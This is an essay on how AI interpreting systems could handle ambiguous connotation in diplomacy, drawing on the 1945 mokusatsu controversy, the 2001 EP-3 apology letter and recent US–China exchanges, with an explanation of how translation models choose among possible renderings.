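# How AI interpreters should handle ambiguous connotation in diplomatic and military exchanges

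## Connotation, ambiguity and the choices an interpreter has

Interpreters handle speech, and translators handle writing, between governments and armed forces that share no language. AI systems now do part of that work. Most of what the two sides exchange has one plain meaning, but some phrases also convey an attitude that no phrase in the other language may match. In linguistics, a word's denotation is what it refers to or literally states, and its connotation is the attitude, tone or implication it carries beyond that. When a competent listener could take a phrase in two ways, the interpreter has to decide what the other side will hear. An AI interpreter's designers have to settle in advance how it will make that decision.

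On 24 January 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke by telephone with Marco Rubio, the new US secretary of state. Near the end Wang used a four-character idiom, 好自为之 (hǎo zì wéi zhī), which word for word is roughly "well, self, do, it". The Chinese foreign ministry's English summary, *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio* (2025), has "I hope you will act accordingly". People's Daily's *对美方说的“好自为之”,如何翻译?* (2025) prints this beside the Chinese sentence, 希望你好自为之. Reuters translated the idiom as "conduct yourself well", according to *PRC Foreign Minister Wang Yi's not-so-subtle reprimand falls on deaf ears*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Both versions ask Rubio to behave properly, but the Reuters wording sounds like a superior lecturing a subordinate, while the ministry's could pass between colleagues. The Chinese news site Huanqiu read the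 Reuters wording as a warning and admonition, and explained the ministry's as a continuation of the previous sentence, in which Wang said that big countries should behave like big countries.

Chinese speakers disagree about the tone too. A dictionary of idioms that Language Log cites, by way of the South China Morning Post, treats the phrase as advice. A social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV said it could mean a casual "suit yourself", a sterner "behave yourself", a contemptuous "take care of yourself", or something close to outright rejection. The state news agency Xinhua chose another English wording in *China, U.S. should find right way to get along in new era* (2025), where Wang hopes that Rubio will "make the right decisions".

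Tone and content are not always so easy to separate. In November 2021 Xi Jinping warned Joe Biden over Taiwan with an old saying about fire, 玩火者必自焚. The official English was "Whoever plays with fire will get burnt", as printed under the Chinese in the language magazine 英语世界's *习近平同美国总统拜登举行视频会晤* (2021). Eight months later Xi used a version one character shorter, 玩火必自焚, which appears in the bilingual text of Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统拜登通电话* (2022). The official English in *President Xi Jinping Speaks with US President Joe Biden on the Phone* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, was "Those who play with fire will perish by it". The two translations differ in what they predict as well as in menace, because people who get burnt usually survive.

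The harsher wording has some support, since 自焚, "to burn oneself", is also the ordinary Chinese term for self-immolation. A reader's question in Language Log's *He who plays with fire will get burned* traces the same English words to earlier threats by Chinese officials, during the 2019 Hong Kong protests. But Bell (2022), in *Translators and traitors*, called the wording a contentious rendering, and a report of the call by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, *Xi, Biden discuss matters of 'mutual interest'* (2022), cited Xinhua for a milder one, "will eventually get burned".

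### Where the doubt comes from

A phrase is ambiguous when it has separate meanings and the listener must choose between them. It is vague when it has a single meaning with unclear limits. "We will answer soon" is vague because "soon" doesn't specify a number of days. "We will answer this attack" is ambiguous because the answer could be a public statement or a missile strike. A listener would ask the speaker "which of these did you mean?" about an ambiguous phrase and "where do you draw the line?" about a vague one. Vagueness is usually easier to preserve in translation, since most languages have a word about as imprecise as "soon". Ambiguity is harder to preserve because the other language often has no word with the same two meanings as "answer".

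The border between ambiguity and vagueness is unclear, as *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in describing a system that turns loose criteria such as "originality" into something a computer can measure. Wang's idiom is close to that border. Its tones range from mild to harsh, which looks like vagueness. But a minister who hears advice may well reply differently from one who hears contempt, so for the interpreter these are two separate readings.

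Sometimes the original audience would notice no ambiguity, and the interpreter has to make a choice only because of the target language's grammar or vocabulary. The 2022 version of the fire saying, word for word "play fire, surely burn self", has no grammatical subject. That is normal in Chinese, but an English sentence normally needs one. The ministry supplied "those who", which lets the listener think the warning is for somebody else, whereas "if you play with fire, you will get burnt" would have pointed at Biden. An interpreter working from English into Chinese faces a similar choice, because Chinese has a plain "you" (你) and a more respectful one (您), and an American's "you" doesn't indicate which is meant.

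This matters when someone considers asking the speaker what they meant. A speaker who used an ambiguous phrase usually had one of its readings in mind and can say which, but one whose language doesn't require the distinction may not have considered it and will make up an answer on the spot. Holter and colleagues describe something similar among users of their kind of system, who may discover the relevant distinctions only after seeing how the software has applied their words.

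Ambiguity can be accidental, when a speaker means one thing and overlooks another possible meaning, or deliberate, when the speaker picks wording that each side can read in its own way. Bădulescu and Palade, in *Translation and Interpretation*, separate semantic ambiguity, where a statement has several meanings, from strategic ambiguity, which lies in the relation between the utterance, its speaker and its addressee. They quote the scholar Constance Villar, who says that an ambiguous message keeps the other side in doubt, and that the sender may clarify it if the reaction is favourable but often leaves it ambiguous.

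It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an ambiguity is deliberate. Zichen Wang, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, told reporters in a story carried by Arab News that the confusion over 好自为之 was "an intended effect", a way to warn while staying courteous. Victor Mair, replying to readers at Language Log, held that the foreign minister did not understand his own phrase. One of those readers found nothing confusing about it and took it as an insult thinly disguised as politeness. An interpreter has the advantage of having followed the talks, but may still have to guess.

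### Five responses

An interpreter who notices a second possible meaning can respond in one of five ways. These differ in how much time they take, how much the listener learns about the ambiguity, and who ends up choosing the meaning.

The interpreter can **commit** to one rendering, choosing it alone and giving no sign that another reading exists. This is the fastest course and the least candid, because the listener cannot tell a doubtful phrase from a settled one. *When Diplomacy Is Lost in Translation* (Wu, 2021) describes how Mao Zedong dismissed the atomic bomb as a "paper tiger" to the American journalist Anna Louise Strong in 1946. His propaganda minister, Lu Dingyi, was interpreting and said "scarecrow", a word that Strong would know but that weakened the criticism. When Strong did not react, Mao stopped and asked what she had understood. She guessed that it meant something put in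 a rice paddy to scare birds, and Mao corrected her in English. He could do so because he was watching her reaction and knew some English.

Committing can also be tactful. Wu recounts that at the 2021 US–China talks in Alaska, the Chinese interpreter Zhang Jing translated the catchphrase "We Chinese Aren't Buying It!" as "This is not the way to deal with the Chinese people". Americans who didn't know Chinese could not tell that the original was blunter.

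The interpreter can **preserve** the ambiguity by looking for a rendering that is open to the same readings as the original. "Get burnt" works fairly well for the fire saying, since English speakers use it for both a singed finger and a ruined investor. The speaker keeps control of the ambiguity, and the listener is about as unsure of the meaning as a native listener would be, though he may blame the interpreter for the vagueness. Finding such a rendering takes time, and the search can fail because many phrases have no such counterpart.

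The interpreter can **flag** the ambiguity by giving one rendering and noting that the phrase has another reading that could matter, for example "this can also be a reprimand". A spoken note takes a few seconds, a written one takes a line, and both take some of the listener's attention. The listener can then choose between the readings, and learns more than under any other response except, perhaps, a question asked openly. Flagging may work against the speaker, though, because if Wang Yi wanted a courtesy to half hide his reprimand, the note would expose it.

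The interpreter can **ask the speaker** what was meant before passing anything on. This leaves the decision to the person who knows best, but it takes a full exchange, sometimes two. Holter and colleagues make the general point that a system cannot feasibly ask about every possible interpretation, and should ask only where the answer is worth more than the interruption. How candid the question can be depends on who hears it, because the other delegation would learn from it that there was a second reading. If the ambiguity was deliberate, the question is awkward whoever hears it, because the speaker must either give up the ambiguity by answering or draw attention to it by declining.

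A machine can stop and **hand the phrase over to a human**. This is the slowest option unless that person is already on the line, and both sides may notice the pause. The human must then choose among the other four options, but may know things about the talks that the machine doesn't, and can be held responsible for the choice.

Professional codes narrow these options for human interpreters. So, more bluntly, does the clock.

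### How much room there is for a note

In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, usually a few seconds behind. Bădulescu and Palade say this takes intense concentration, fast reflexes and self-control, and that practitioners differ in style, with some giving only the essentials and others reformulating the whole speech. The interpreter has almost no time to add a spoken note. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a ten-word note takes four seconds, during which the speaker says ten more words that the interpreter must either remember or drop.

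In consecutive interpreting, the speaker stops after each passage so that the interpreter can render it. The pause gives the interpreter time to add a sentence of explanation or ask a quick question. However, the interpreter works partly by condensing, and can drop an ambiguous phrase without considering its tone. Bădulescu and Palade name the capacity to synthesise as the dominant skill.

A translator of documents works alone, often for hours, and can add a footnote, put the original phrase in brackets or write a covering memo. The reader can also check the source. Arab News reported that Rubio recommended this at his confirmation hearing, advising against reading the English versions of Xi's words that China puts out because "the English translation is never right". But Bădulescu and Palade observe that the author of a written message cannot take a phrase back on seeing the other side's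 reaction.

The same remark can be translated in more than one of these modes. The English versions of Wang's idiom quoted above are all written, and their writers had some time to weigh them. Rubio presumably heard a spoken rendering on the telephone, which the ministry's summary does not record. According to Arab News, the American statement on the call did not mention the phrase.

AI systems work in all three modes. They provide live captions or a voice in an earpiece, run on a device that two people take turns speaking into, and translate documents. A screen eases the limits a little because it can show a note while the speech continues, though somebody still has to read the note.

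### One sentence out of many

A human interpreter who hesitates between two renderings may reveal the doubt by pausing. A translation model can give two renderings similar scores, but the user does not normally see them.

The model builds its output in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the source text and the output so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete rendering *y* of a source text *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

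P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The model assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible translations. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one. It may choose the most likely token at each step, extend several partial translations at once and keep the best, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Whichever method is used, the user usually receives one translation.

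Suppose a model interpreting Wang's sentence has produced "I hope you will" and gives a probability of 55% to "act accordingly" and 45% to "behave yourself". If decoding always takes the likeliest continuation, every reader gets "I hope you will act accordingly", just as they would if the probabilities were 99% and 1%. If decoding draws at random, about 55% of readers get the courteous sentence and 45% get the scolding one. Each reader still sees a single sentence with no sign of the model's uncertainty, and two members of the same delegation could go into a meeting with different versions.

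How much a reader loses by this depends on whether the model's 55% is well calibrated. If it is, and a document contains five such phrases, each independent of the others, the reader has about a 5% chance (0.55 to the fifth power) of getting the right tone for all five.

A system that prints the most probable wording can convey the less probable reading, because one reading can have several wordings. If the two earlier figures are reversed, the stern reading has 55% and the courteous one 45%. The courteous reading might have only one natural wording, "act accordingly", which gets the full 45%, while the stern reading is split between "behave yourself" at 30% and "conduct yourself properly" at 25%. The system would then print "act accordingly", even though the model gave the stern reading the higher probability.

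A sentence can have several valid translations without being ambiguous. A model may split its probability between "begin" and "start", for example, so a spread over wordings does not prove that there is a second reading. Checking for one requires sampling many outputs and sorting them by meaning. Holter and colleagues note that researchers have used the spread of a model's sampled outputs as a rough proxy for ambiguity. A developer can also have the system list its leading candidates, or instruct a chat model to mention a second reading where it finds one. Otherwise, the reader will usually see only the final translation, even if the model compared both wordings in its written reasoning.

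## Mokusatsu, 1945: one word in Japan's answer to the Potsdam Declaration

The best-known argument for telling readers about a second reading comes from one Japanese word, *mokusatsu* (黙殺), whose two characters mean "silence" and "kill". In July 1945 Japan's prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, reportedly used it in response to an Allied demand for surrender, and American and Japanese translators both chose the English word "ignore". Nine days later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Translation teachers still tell a story that Suzuki meant only "no comment" and that a better translation could have saved the city.

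### From the declaration to the headline

In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, the United States, Britain and China called for the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and warned that the alternative was "prompt and utter destruction". The fifth of its thirteen points ruled out bargaining, because the Allies would not change their terms and would "brook no delay" (Wiley, *The Uncertain Summer of 1945*). The declaration did not mention the emperor's future. Stalin did not sign it, which encouraged those in Tokyo who hoped he would mediate.

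American shortwave stations began sending the declaration at 5 a.m. on 27 July, Tokyo time. *Racing the Enemy* (Hasegawa, 2005) reconstructs the dispute that followed. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, wanted to wait for Moscow's reply to Japan's request for mediation before accepting the terms or rejecting them. The war minister and the chiefs of staff wanted to denounce the terms. That afternoon the cabinet reached a compromise that newspapers would summarise the declaration as minor news, without official comment.

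The compromise did not last the day. That afternoon Domei, Japan's semi-official news agency, cited authoritative sources in reporting that the government would ignore the declaration and fight "to the bitter end". The Associated Press picked up the broadcast in San Francisco. Its story began by saying that Japan would ignore the ultimatum and had yet to respond officially, but the second paragraph described the government as rejecting it. On the morning of 28 July the newspaper Asahi Shimbun ran the headline "The Government Intends to Mokusatsu". The military chiefs again demanded a denunciation. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, suggested that Suzuki instead announce that the government would ignore the declaration, and Suzuki agreed.

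Prime Minister Suzuki met the press at 3 p.m. The American translation of his answer, *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki*, is document 1258 in the State Department's series Foreign Relations of the United States. In that translation, Suzuki called the declaration "nothing but a rehash of the Cairo Declaration", an Allied statement of 1943. He said the government did not find "any important value in it" and could only "ignore it entirely" and "resolutely fight for the successful conclusion of this war".

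The translators worked for the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service, which monitored foreign radio for the US government. They did not hear Suzuki speak, but had a Domei text in *romaji*, Japanese written in Latin letters, which Radio Tokyo transmitted 25 hours after the press conference began. According to Naimushin's *Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations* (2021), Domei's own English version also used "ignore". Wiley quotes the New York Times headline of 30 July as "Japan Officially Turns Down Allied Surrender Ultimatum".

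Suzuki may never have said "mokusatsu". Domei's translator, Saiji Hasegawa, who shares the historian's surname, attended the press conference and remembered the answer as "No comment". The historian Hasegawa finds it plausible that reporters attributed the word to Suzuki after seeing it in that morning's headlines. If they did, the error was already in the Japanese reports, and no translator abroad could have discovered it from the text that Radio Tokyo sent.

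### The case for noting both meanings

In 1968 the technical journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, printed an essay called *Mokusatsu*. The agency blacked out the author's name before releasing the essay, but Naimushin identifies him as Harry G. Rosenbluh, an NSA linguist whose work included checking translations.

Rosenbluh held that when a word allows more than one translation, the translator should tell the reader so, "provided that there is no way of clearing up the ambiguity by research". In his view, whoever chose one meaning of *mokusatsu* without adding a note badly failed readers who knew no Japanese and would never see the original. Those readers could not know that the translator had made a choice. Given both meanings, they could have decided for themselves how to respond.

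In his second example, the principle works well. Suppose a report says that a Cuban farmer has "placed a bomb" near the fence of the US naval base at Guantanamo. The same Spanish words could mean that he has "installed a pump", since *bomba* means both. If the report contains nothing else about the farmer, a translator has no grounds for choosing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would want to know that the word could mean a pump.

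Rosenbluh also tried to explain why translators seldom write such notes. Many think that admitting doubt makes them look inadequate, although a wrong guess would hurt their reputation more. Others have supervisors who assume that every foreign word has one English equivalent. He imagined a private, the department's top Japanese translator, explaining to a Pentagon colonel that *mokusatsu* has two meanings. The colonel bellows at the private and refuses to take this to the Joint Chiefs, because he has to give them "straight facts, not multiple-choice tests".

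Rosenbluh invented the scene and meant the colonel to look foolish, but the colonel has a point. If the private only lists the word's possible meanings, the colonel has to choose among them without knowing Japanese, although the private can read the rest of what Suzuki said and is better able to choose.

The essay does not quote the rest. It states that Suzuki replied that he was withholding comment, which is the point in dispute. The dictionary entry for *mokusatsu* at the top of the essay does not include "withhold comment" either. The nearest senses are "ignore [by keeping silence]" and "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity".

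Rosenbluh put much of the blame on Suzuki, who could have said plainly that the cabinet had not reached a decision. Rosenbluh suspected that Japanese politicians liked the word because they could back out of it later. If so, the ambiguity was deliberate, though the Allies had no part in choosing it.

### The rest of the answer

Naimushin, who teaches translation in Sofia, argues that there was no mistranslation. He says Rosenbluh's own condition was not met, because a translator could resolve the doubt by reading the whole answer. Suzuki had just said that the declaration had no important value, and he went on to promise that Japan would fight. Both statements still stand if "ignore" is replaced with "withhold comment". The Allies had demanded immediate surrender, so any other answer was a refusal. Naimushin adds that a government asking for time to think would be unlikely to announce that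 it meant to keep fighting in the meantime.

Other scholars agree with him. The historian Richard Rhodes wrote that people could debate the word, but that the rest of the statement left hardly any doubt that Japan intended to fight on. Chalmers Johnson, a specialist on Japanese politics, went further and denied that *mokusatsu* implies "no comment" even obliquely.

Document 1258 supports Naimushin on the wording. The monitors' introduction also gives some of the setting, a press conference of about an hour in which Suzuki expressed "strong conviction of sure Japanese victory". But the State Department's editors did not treat his intention as settled. Their footnote on *mokusatsu* refers readers to two works that discuss whether he meant to reject the declaration.

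Naimushin writes that President Truman received the version with "ignore entirely". In another footnote, the editors say only that this was "apparently" the rejection Truman had in mind, and that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, seems to have seen a different English version, with the more scornful phrase "unworthy of public notice". In his memoirs, which Hasegawa quotes, Truman recalls Japanese descriptions of the declaration as "absurd" and "presumptuous". Hasegawa attributes these to newspaper editorials, so some of the contempt that reached American leaders did not come from the monitors' choice of word.

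### A story from 1950 and a dictionary from 1954

Naimushin traces the mistranslation story to Kazuo Kawai, a lecturer in Far Eastern history at Stanford University. In a 1950 article, Kawai argued that *mokusatsu* was "quite a different thing from rejection", and that "withhold comment" would have been the right translation and would have prevented the bombing. Naimushin found no earlier mention of a mistranslation. William Coughlin repeated the argument in a 1953 Harper's Magazine article, "The Great Mokusatsu Mistake", and two books took it up the following year.

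In 1968 Rosenbluh called the story well known to linguists. For it he cited a popular history and an unsigned magazine article, but not the State Department's volume, which had published Suzuki's answer in 1960.

Rosenbluh judged a translator of 1945 by a dictionary definition published nine years later, although the dictionary seems to be independent evidence. Naimushin compared editions of Kenkyusha's Japanese–English dictionary and found that those of 1918 and 1931 defined *mokusatsu* as "take no notice of, ignore" and "treat with silent contempt". The milder "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", which Rosenbluh's epigraph includes, first appeared in the third edition, in 1954.

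Naimushin claims that the dictionary added the sense to support Kawai's story. The dates fit, but he offers no evidence about the editors' motives. Lexicographers also add senses that people already use, sometimes after many years of use, so the 1931 entry doesn't prove that nobody used the word mildly in 1945. It does show what a translator would have found when looking up the word.

One of Naimushin's supporting arguments is weaker. Saiji Hasegawa, the Domei translator, later said that he should have written "no comment", but that nobody in Japan knew the expression at the time. Naimushin takes "the expression" to be *mokusatsu* and concludes that translators on both sides must have had to look it up. Hasegawa more likely meant the English phrase "no comment", because *mokusatsu* had been in the dictionary since 1918 and Asahi's editors expected their readers to understand it in a headline.

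### What the cabinet had decided

Hasegawa gives the ambiguity more weight than Naimushin does, but he does not blame the translators. He argues that "ignore" and "reject" differ substantially in English, and that the Japanese government never rejected the declaration. On 2 August Togo cabled his ambassador in Moscow that there was "a disposition" to use the declaration as the basis for studying peace terms. American codebreakers were reading these cables, and Hasegawa concludes that Truman and his advisers must have known that Tokyo's real position differed from the one announced on its radio. But he accepts that there was no realistic chance Japan would agree to the terms at the end of July.

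The historian Richard Frank, in *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, replies that the declaration allowed no delay, so failing to answer it was a rejection. He considers it irrelevant that the Allies broadcast their terms instead of delivering a formal note, because Suzuki also responded through the press. Frank also cites private remarks by Japanese leaders. Yonai told an aide that there was "no need to rush". Suzuki told a group of advisers that if Japan held firm, the Allies would "yield before we do".

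These remarks are strong evidence against the idea that Suzuki was politely asking for time. But the American monitors could not have known about them, and presumably knew nothing of Togo's cables either. They were translating a public statement, and its message to the Allies was clear enough from the sentences around *mokusatsu*.

Those sentences are much weaker evidence of what the cabinet had decided. A divided government that feared its own army would probably promise in public to fight on, whatever it was discussing in private. Suppose an analyst initially considers it equally likely that the cabinet was set on refusal or undecided. If a cabinet set on refusal would certainly make such a promise, and an undecided one would make it 80% of the time, the promise should raise the analyst's estimate of a firm refusal only from 50% to about 56% (1 divided by 1.8). Naimushin is therefore right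 that the answer was a public refusal, and Hasegawa can still be right that the government had not made up its mind.

The Japanese had the best opportunity to correct a misunderstanding. Saiji Hasegawa was in the room, worked for the same side as Suzuki, and could have asked Suzuki's staff how they wanted the word translated. According to Hasegawa, the leaders who favoured peace knew how the American press was reporting the answer. Togo wrote in his memoirs that he protested, was told there was no way to correct the statement, and took no further action.

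It is also doubtful that a translator's note on the word would have stopped the bombing. The order authorising the use of atomic bombs went out on 25 July, the day before the declaration. Frank points out that the order set a date of "after about 3 August", which left time to cancel if Japan accepted. But American leaders did not expect Japan to accept. Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July, three days before Suzuki spoke, that he was "sure they will not do that".

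### Three outputs from a machine

Suppose an AI system has to translate the same *romaji* text for an American official. It could commit to "ignore it entirely", as the monitors did. The official would still learn the main point, that Japan will not surrender now. This translation also loses less than the legend suggests, because "ignore" keeps some of the original's range: people ignore insults, but also letters they are not ready to answer. The wording hardened afterwards, when the Associated Press went from "ignored" to "rejected" within one story and a headline writer in New York chose "Officially Turns Down". A more careful translation might not have prevented either change.

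The system could instead print "ignore" with a flag on the word alone:

> *Mokusatsu* can mean "treat with silent contempt" or "withhold comment".

Rosenbluh asked for roughly this note. It could mislead even a reader who accepts that both senses exist, because listing them side by side makes them look equally likely, and nothing in the note indicates that the rest of the answer bears on the choice. An official who sees only the note, perhaps in a summary, may believe that Japan has not yet responded and that a proper reply is coming. But even with the milder sense, the full sentence reads something like "we can only withhold comment and resolutely fight", which is not an offer to talk.

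An unnecessary warning can do harm even when a city is at stake, because it can cause delay. Frank notes that large numbers of civilians in Asia were dying every day that the war continued. Repeated false alarms are also a risk, because an official who has read several notes that changed nothing may skip the one about the pump.

A third possibility is a note that weighs the whole statement:

"Ignore" (*mokusatsu*) may express contempt or simply mean giving no reply. Either way, the speaker says the declaration has no important value and that Japan will "resolutely fight". He does not ask for time or promise a later answer.

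This is also a flag, but it shows the official that only the tone is uncertain, not the refusal. The colonel could take it to the Joint Chiefs without leaving them to choose among several possible meanings. It also covers only the statement and makes no claim about what the cabinet has decided.

Such a note takes longer to read, at about 40 words for one verb, and it depends on the system's judgement. An official can use a dictionary to check a flag that a word has two senses, but cannot easily check an assurance that the context settles which one is meant. If the system is wrong, the note will hide a real ambiguity behind a confident explanation. Quoting the words it relies on, as this note does with "resolutely fight", at least shows a second translator where to look.

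The right output also depends on how much of the text the system has. If it had only Asahi's headline, "The Government Intends to Mokusatsu", it would lack Suzuki's dismissive remark about the declaration's value and his promise to fight. Flagging both senses of the word would then be accurate, provided the system also noted how little context it had. Live interpreting creates the same problem for a few seconds. In Suzuki's answer, the remark comes before *mokusatsu* and the promise comes after it, so a system that flags the word immediately has only part of the evidence and would do better to wait for the end of the sentence.

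### What later texts teach a model

Today's language models have an additional problem with this word because they learn from texts written long after 1945, including dictionaries with the milder sense, Rosenbluh's essay and many lists of famous translation mistakes. The mistranslation story also survives in ordinary historical writing. Shingetsu News Agency's *Kantaro Suzuki and Unconditional Surrender* (2024) reports that Suzuki said the declaration offered nothing new, so Japan "would not comment on it", and that Washington took this for a firm rejection. It omits his promise to fight. Even Wiley, writing for an NSA journal fifty years after the war, ends the quotation at "We must *mokusatsu* it".

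A model trained on enough of these retellings may give "withhold comment" a high probability for reasons largely unrelated to how Japanese speakers used the word in 1945. Its estimate would be badly calibrated, and an AI interpreter that flagged an ambiguity based on it would present the legend as linguistic knowledge. Sampling many translations from the same model and sorting them by meaning would not reveal the mistake, because every sample would reflect the same training.

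Letting the system look the word up could make matters worse. It might find the milder sense in a 1954 dictionary and in Rosenbluh's essay, and count them as two independent sources. But the essay quotes the dictionary, and if Naimushin is right about the editors' motives, the dictionary was following Kawai.

A developer can reduce this risk by having the system record the date of each piece of evidence and give more weight to what people wrote at the time. For *mokusatsu*, that evidence would include the 1931 dictionary, the newspapers of 28 July and above all Domei's dispatch of 27 July. In that dispatch, a day before Suzuki met the press, Domei said that Japan would ignore the declaration and go on fighting.

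## "Very sorry", 2001: a letter that needed two readings

Rosenbluh wanted translators to report the second meaning of words like *mokusatsu* because he thought readers who knew about it would make better decisions. But in April 2001, the United States and China ended a crisis with a letter in which the American ambassador in Beijing twice used the phrase "very sorry" to China's foreign minister. Washington could present the phrase to its public as sympathy while Beijing announced it as an apology, and a note setting out both meanings might have made the crisis harder to end.

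### Six drafts

On the morning of 1 April a US Navy EP-3, a propeller plane carrying listening equipment, collided with a Chinese fighter about 100 kilometres off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, where China detained its 24 American crew members. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

Within hours, China demanded an apology, using the word *daoqian*, according to The Seattle Times' *How to say 'sorry' in China?* (2001). Three days later, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, offered "regret". President Bush's spokesman insisted that the United States "did nothing wrong", according to *White House Report on China, Wednesday, April 4, 2001* (2001).

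A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2001) argued that an apology would concede that American surveillance flights near China broke international law. Experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why it's so difficult for the US to offer a full apology* thought it would also help China argue that it could keep the plane as "found property". In Fox News' *Regret Is Nice, but It's Not What China Wants*, the China scholar Perry Link said that people in China establish right and wrong "by having someone make a formal apology, often in writing". The two governments therefore had much the same idea of what *daoqian* would mean, which is why China demanded it and the United States refused.

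The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, negotiated mainly with Zhou Wenzhong of the Chinese foreign ministry. *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009) gives a draft-by-draft account of what followed. Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister who received the letter, tells the story as a Chinese victory.

By his account, China wanted the Americans to apologise "in ordinary English" for the collision, the loss of the pilot and the unauthorised landing. The first American draft, on 5 April, expressed only "concern" for the pilot. The second offered regret but said that the United States could not apologise for an accident. The Americans said that President Bush had approved the third and that they would make no more changes, then sent a fourth the next day. "Very sorry" first appeared in the fifth draft, on the evening of 8 April, which Tang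 thought basically met China's demands. The sixth made small changes to the wording.

A senior Bush administration official agreed that the phrase mattered, telling the Los Angeles Times that adding "very" broke the stalemate (*'Very Sorry' Proves to Be Key Phrase*). In English, "very" strengthens the regret without turning it into an admission of fault, but it gave Chinese translators grounds for choosing a weightier expression than the ones Beijing had already rejected.

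Prueher delivered the letter on 11 April. The text, *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001* (Prueher, 2001), asks Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". English speakers say this at funerals to people they have never harmed. The second "very sorry", that "the entering of China's airspace and the landing did not have verbal clearance", is closer to an apology because it concerns something the Americans did. Even so, it does not say who entered or landed. The word "verbal" also leaves room for the argument, made one sentence earlier, that the crew had followed international emergency procedures.

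Prueher did not apologise for the collision, and his letter left discussion of its causes to a meeting on 18 April. China released the crew on 12 April.

### Choosing a Chinese "sorry"

The English word "sorry" can express either sympathy or guilt. Chinese has several expressions for these meanings, which differ in how much blame the speaker accepts. The glosses below draw mainly on two experts: Lu Jianming, a Peking University linguist whom The Seattle Times interviewed, and an unnamed language specialist in the Los Angeles Times.

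| Expression | Usual sense | Implication of fault |
|---|---|---|
| *yihan* (遗憾) | regret that something went against one's wishes | may or may not be the speaker's fault |
| *wanxi* (惋惜) | sorrow or pity over a loss | none |
| *baoqian* (抱歉) | sorry, as when one arrives late | some, but often slight |
| *shenbiao qianyi* (深表歉意) | to express deep regret or apology | yes, though possibly with reservations |
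| *daoqian* (道歉) | to apologise for harming somebody | yes |
| *zhengshi daoqian* (正式道歉) | to apologise formally, in a solemn speech or in writing | yes, openly |

The two experts disagree about *baoqian*. Lu said that for an important apology it "is not serious". The specialist in the Los Angeles Times said that, strictly speaking, it does not really differ from *daoqian*. To him, the important part was the character *qian* (歉), which appears in the last four expressions and implies that the speaker is at fault. He doubted that there would have been a way out of the crisis without it.

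The US embassy and Chinese state media each put out a Chinese version of the letter. The fullest comparison is in Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation*:

| Prueher's English | Embassy's Chinese, according to Time | Chinese state media |
|---|---|---|
| "we are very sorry for their loss" | *feichang wanxi* (extremely sorrowful) | *shenbiao qianyi* |
| "very sorry" about the lack of clearance | *feichang baoqian* (extremely sorry) | *shenbiao qianyi* |

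Other accounts of the embassy's wording differ. The Los Angeles Times gives only *feichang baoqian*, without distinguishing between the sentences. A source quoted by Elleman (2019), in *The EP-3 Standoff and Diplomatic Resolution (2001)*, claims that the embassy used only *wanxi* and that Chinese officials used *feichang baoqian* as well. Time's account is the most likely to be right because it assigns each phrase to a particular sentence, and the other two accounts could have come from people who looked at only one sentence. The exact wording is not settled, but none of the three accounts says the embassy used *daoqian* or *shenbiao qianyi*.

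If Time is right, the embassy's translator rendered the letter's two uses of "very sorry" differently. For Wang's death, where the two sides disagreed about blame, the translator chose a word without *qian*. For the landing, where the Americans had conceded a missing clearance, the translator accepted *qian*. State media used one phrase for both, which extended the admission implied by *qian* to the death. The English allows both readings, so neither version is a plain mistranslation.

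Preserving the ambiguity would have been difficult. A second linguist told The Seattle Times that *yihan* may or may not have the meaning of *daoqian*, but he added that diplomats cannot consider it serious, and China had already turned down "regret". *Baoqian* is the usual word for English "sorry", but in the sentence about Wang's death it would still have brought in *qian*.

The omissions in Chinese reports may have mattered as much as their choice of words. The Beijing correspondent in CNN's *Standoff Between U.S. and China Drawing to a Close* (2001) noticed that the reports left out the passage in which the Americans called the landing an emergency. People's Daily Online's English summary, *US Side Must Take Full Responsibility for Incident* (2001), leaves it out too. Without that passage, landing without clearance sounds like trespassing, and flagging the word "sorry" would not have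 corrected that impression.

*Interpersonal Prominence and International Presence* (Zhang, 2015) compares the Chinese and English texts about the crisis on the Chinese foreign ministry's website and concludes that national interest led translators to omit, amplify or tone down parts of the originals. In 2008 Zhang telephoned the ministry's translation office and learned that its guidelines were "accuracy" and "completeness". When Zhang objected that some of the translations seemed neither accurate nor complete, the translator replied that finding out why was Zhang's job.

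### What the negotiators knew

The ambiguity was deliberate, and the Americans knew roughly how China would use it. The linguist Lewis Glinert interviewed several US officials off the record about this crisis and the apologies that followed NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Apologizing to China* (Glinert, 2010) describes "strategic" ambiguities in what the words meant and what act they performed, such as apologising or offering condolences. The negotiators worked with several written translations and argued over what an apology is.

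Darryl Johnson, who chaired Washington's daily conference calls on the crisis, gave a similar account in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). "We were not prepared to apologize," he recalled, "but we could 'regret' the incident." He said the two sides negotiated the letter line by line. According to Elleman, Prueher later explained that much of negotiating with China consists of building ladders so the Chinese can climb down from untenable positions.

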